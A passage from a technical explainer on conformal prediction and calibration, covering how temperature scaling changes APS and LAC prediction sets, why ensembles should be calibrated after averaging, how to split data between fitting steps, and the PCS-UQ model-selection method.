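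Dabah and Tirer explain the growth by comparing easy images with the hard ones that determine the threshold. A temperature above 1 moves probability from the top labels to the many unlikely ones. This lowers the APS threshold but usually lowers the running totals of easy images more.

In an invented example with 100 classes, a model spreads 0.95 of its probability evenly over ten labels for a hard calibration image. The correct label is ranked last of the ten, so the image's score is 0.95, which becomes the threshold. For an easy image, the model gives 0.96 to the top label, 0.02 to the second and 0.02 to the rest combined, so the prediction set has one label. At a temperature of 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.77, but the easy image's top label falls to 0.70 and its second label rises to only 0.05. The set must then include eight of the very unlikely labels to reach the threshold, so it grows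 to ten labels.

Changing the temperature hardly affects LAC sets because LAC never adds up the small probabilities and its cutoff moves with the probabilities. With two classes, the sets are the same at every temperature.

Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures, one to calibrate the score that the user sees and another only to build the APS or RAPS sets. Lowering the second temperature gives smaller sets, while raising it gives more even coverage across classes. The developer can estimate both effects on the data used to fit the first temperature, then set the threshold on other cases. A hospital that needs a coverage guarantee for each class should still use a separate threshold per class, because adjusting the temperature doesn't provide that guarantee.

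### Why calibration belongs after averaging

Averaging calibrated networks can produce underconfident scores. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, and two networks classify them using different features of the scan. Each network gives a probability of malignancy of either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent given the diagnosis. When both give 0.8, the lesion is malignant in 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94% of cases, but their average is still 0.8. When they disagree, the average of 0.5 is correct.

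Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the general rule for two classes. They measure overconfidence by

D = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

where p is the stated probability of one class and y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 if not. The first term is the actual squared error and the second is the squared error to expect if p were right. D is therefore zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. For an equally weighted ensemble,

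D of the average = average D of the members − 2 × (average squared distance of the members from their mean).

If every member of an ensemble is calibrated, the average of their predictions is underconfident unless the members are identical. If the members are overconfident, as many older networks were, averaging partly corrects them, which helps explain why ensembles are often well calibrated. If the members are already underconfident, averaging makes the predictions more underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the calibration error from 4.9% to 9.1%.

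*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble's confidence in its chosen label can't exceed the members' average confidence in their own top labels. So if the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, an ensemble more accurate than that average must be underconfident.

The remedy is to average the networks' probabilities first and then fit one temperature to the result. In the two-network example, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Rahaman and Thiery found that this order could halve the calibration error of ordinary ensembles trained on little data. The gain was smaller when Wu and Gales used 45,000 training images. Calibrating after averaging instead of before reduced the error from 3.2% to 2.2% for an old, inaccurate network, but only from 1.9% to 1.8% for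 a residual network.

Conformal thresholds should also be set after averaging the networks' predictions. If each of five networks instead has its own prediction set with 90% coverage, and the system keeps the labels that appear in most of the sets, the guaranteed coverage falls to 83%. The system loses the true label only if at least three sets miss it. On average, 0.5 sets miss it, so the system loses it at most 0.5/3, or about 17%, of the time.

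### Which data each step may use

Every added step needs data, and the conformal proof requires calibration cases that no earlier step has used. These steps include fitting the variance output, the temperature and any other setting that affects the nonconformity score.

| Step | Cases it may use |
|---|---|
| Train the networks | Training set |
| Fit the temperature or a post-hoc variance, choose the score | Tuning set, kept out of network training |
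| Set the conformal threshold | Calibration set, unused by the steps above |
| Measure coverage and set size | Test set, unused by any other step |

Calibrating on cases that were also used to fit an earlier step can greatly reduce coverage if that step is flexible. Suppose a developer fits a variance output to the same stops that set the threshold, and it memorises them, so that σ equals the size of the error at each stop. Every normalised score is then 1, so the threshold q is also 1. New stops get intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction, which cover only 68% of Gaussian errors even if σ is correct for those stops.

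A temperature is a single number, so fitting it on the same calibration cases that set the conformal threshold will usually do little harm when there are hundreds of them, but the coverage theorem no longer applies. Pourkamali-Anaraki notes that this practice is common, and Bethell and colleagues also fit their score correction on the cases that set the threshold. Dabah and Tirer used separate cases for the temperature and the threshold.

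Using separate cases to fit the temperature and set the threshold makes coverage only slightly more variable. With 1,000 held-out cases, using 200 for the temperature and 800 for the threshold raises the standard deviation of coverage from 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points. Trying many scores on the same cases and keeping the one with the smallest calibrated sets is a more serious form of reuse, because those sets may be small partly by luck. The developer should choose the score on the tuning set, or set the threshold again on new cases afterwards.

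### Adding model selection

Conformal prediction works with any model, but a bad model produces wide intervals. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that removes bad models first. It trains several kinds of algorithm, keeps at most the three that predict best on validation data, and refits those on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the data with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the cases, so every case has predictions from models that were not trained on it. The method forms an interval for each case from the percentiles of those predictions. It then stretches all the intervals around their medians by one factor, chosen so that they cover 90% of the cases.

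On 17 regression datasets, PCS-UQ reached 90% coverage with intervals 24% narrower on average than those of standard split conformal prediction and 22% narrower than those from normalised scores. Each conformal method used the algorithm that gave it the narrowest intervals on average. Some of the gain probably comes from averaging many models, since the conformal methods used only one. Keeping more of the weaker algorithms widened the intervals, which supports the screening step.

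Multiplying interval widths by a factor also worked better in subgroups than adding a constant. For house prices in Miami, extending both ends of every interval by the same amount gave less than 90% coverage for houses above 2,850 square feet, while multiplying the widths reached 90%. Predictions for large houses were more uncertain, and a constant did not widen their intervals enough.

The main form of PCS-UQ has no coverage theorem because it uses the same data to select models and to calibrate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a version with separate training, validation and calibration sets is a form of split conformal prediction and has the usual coverage guarantee, but splitting the data leaves less for each step. The bootstrap is also slow for large networks. On CIFAR-100, the full method took 350 minutes and produced prediction sets averaging 3.7 labels, while APS took two minutes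 and averaged 6.8. A faster version that trains one network and replaces the bootstrap with dropout took four minutes and averaged 4.4 labels.
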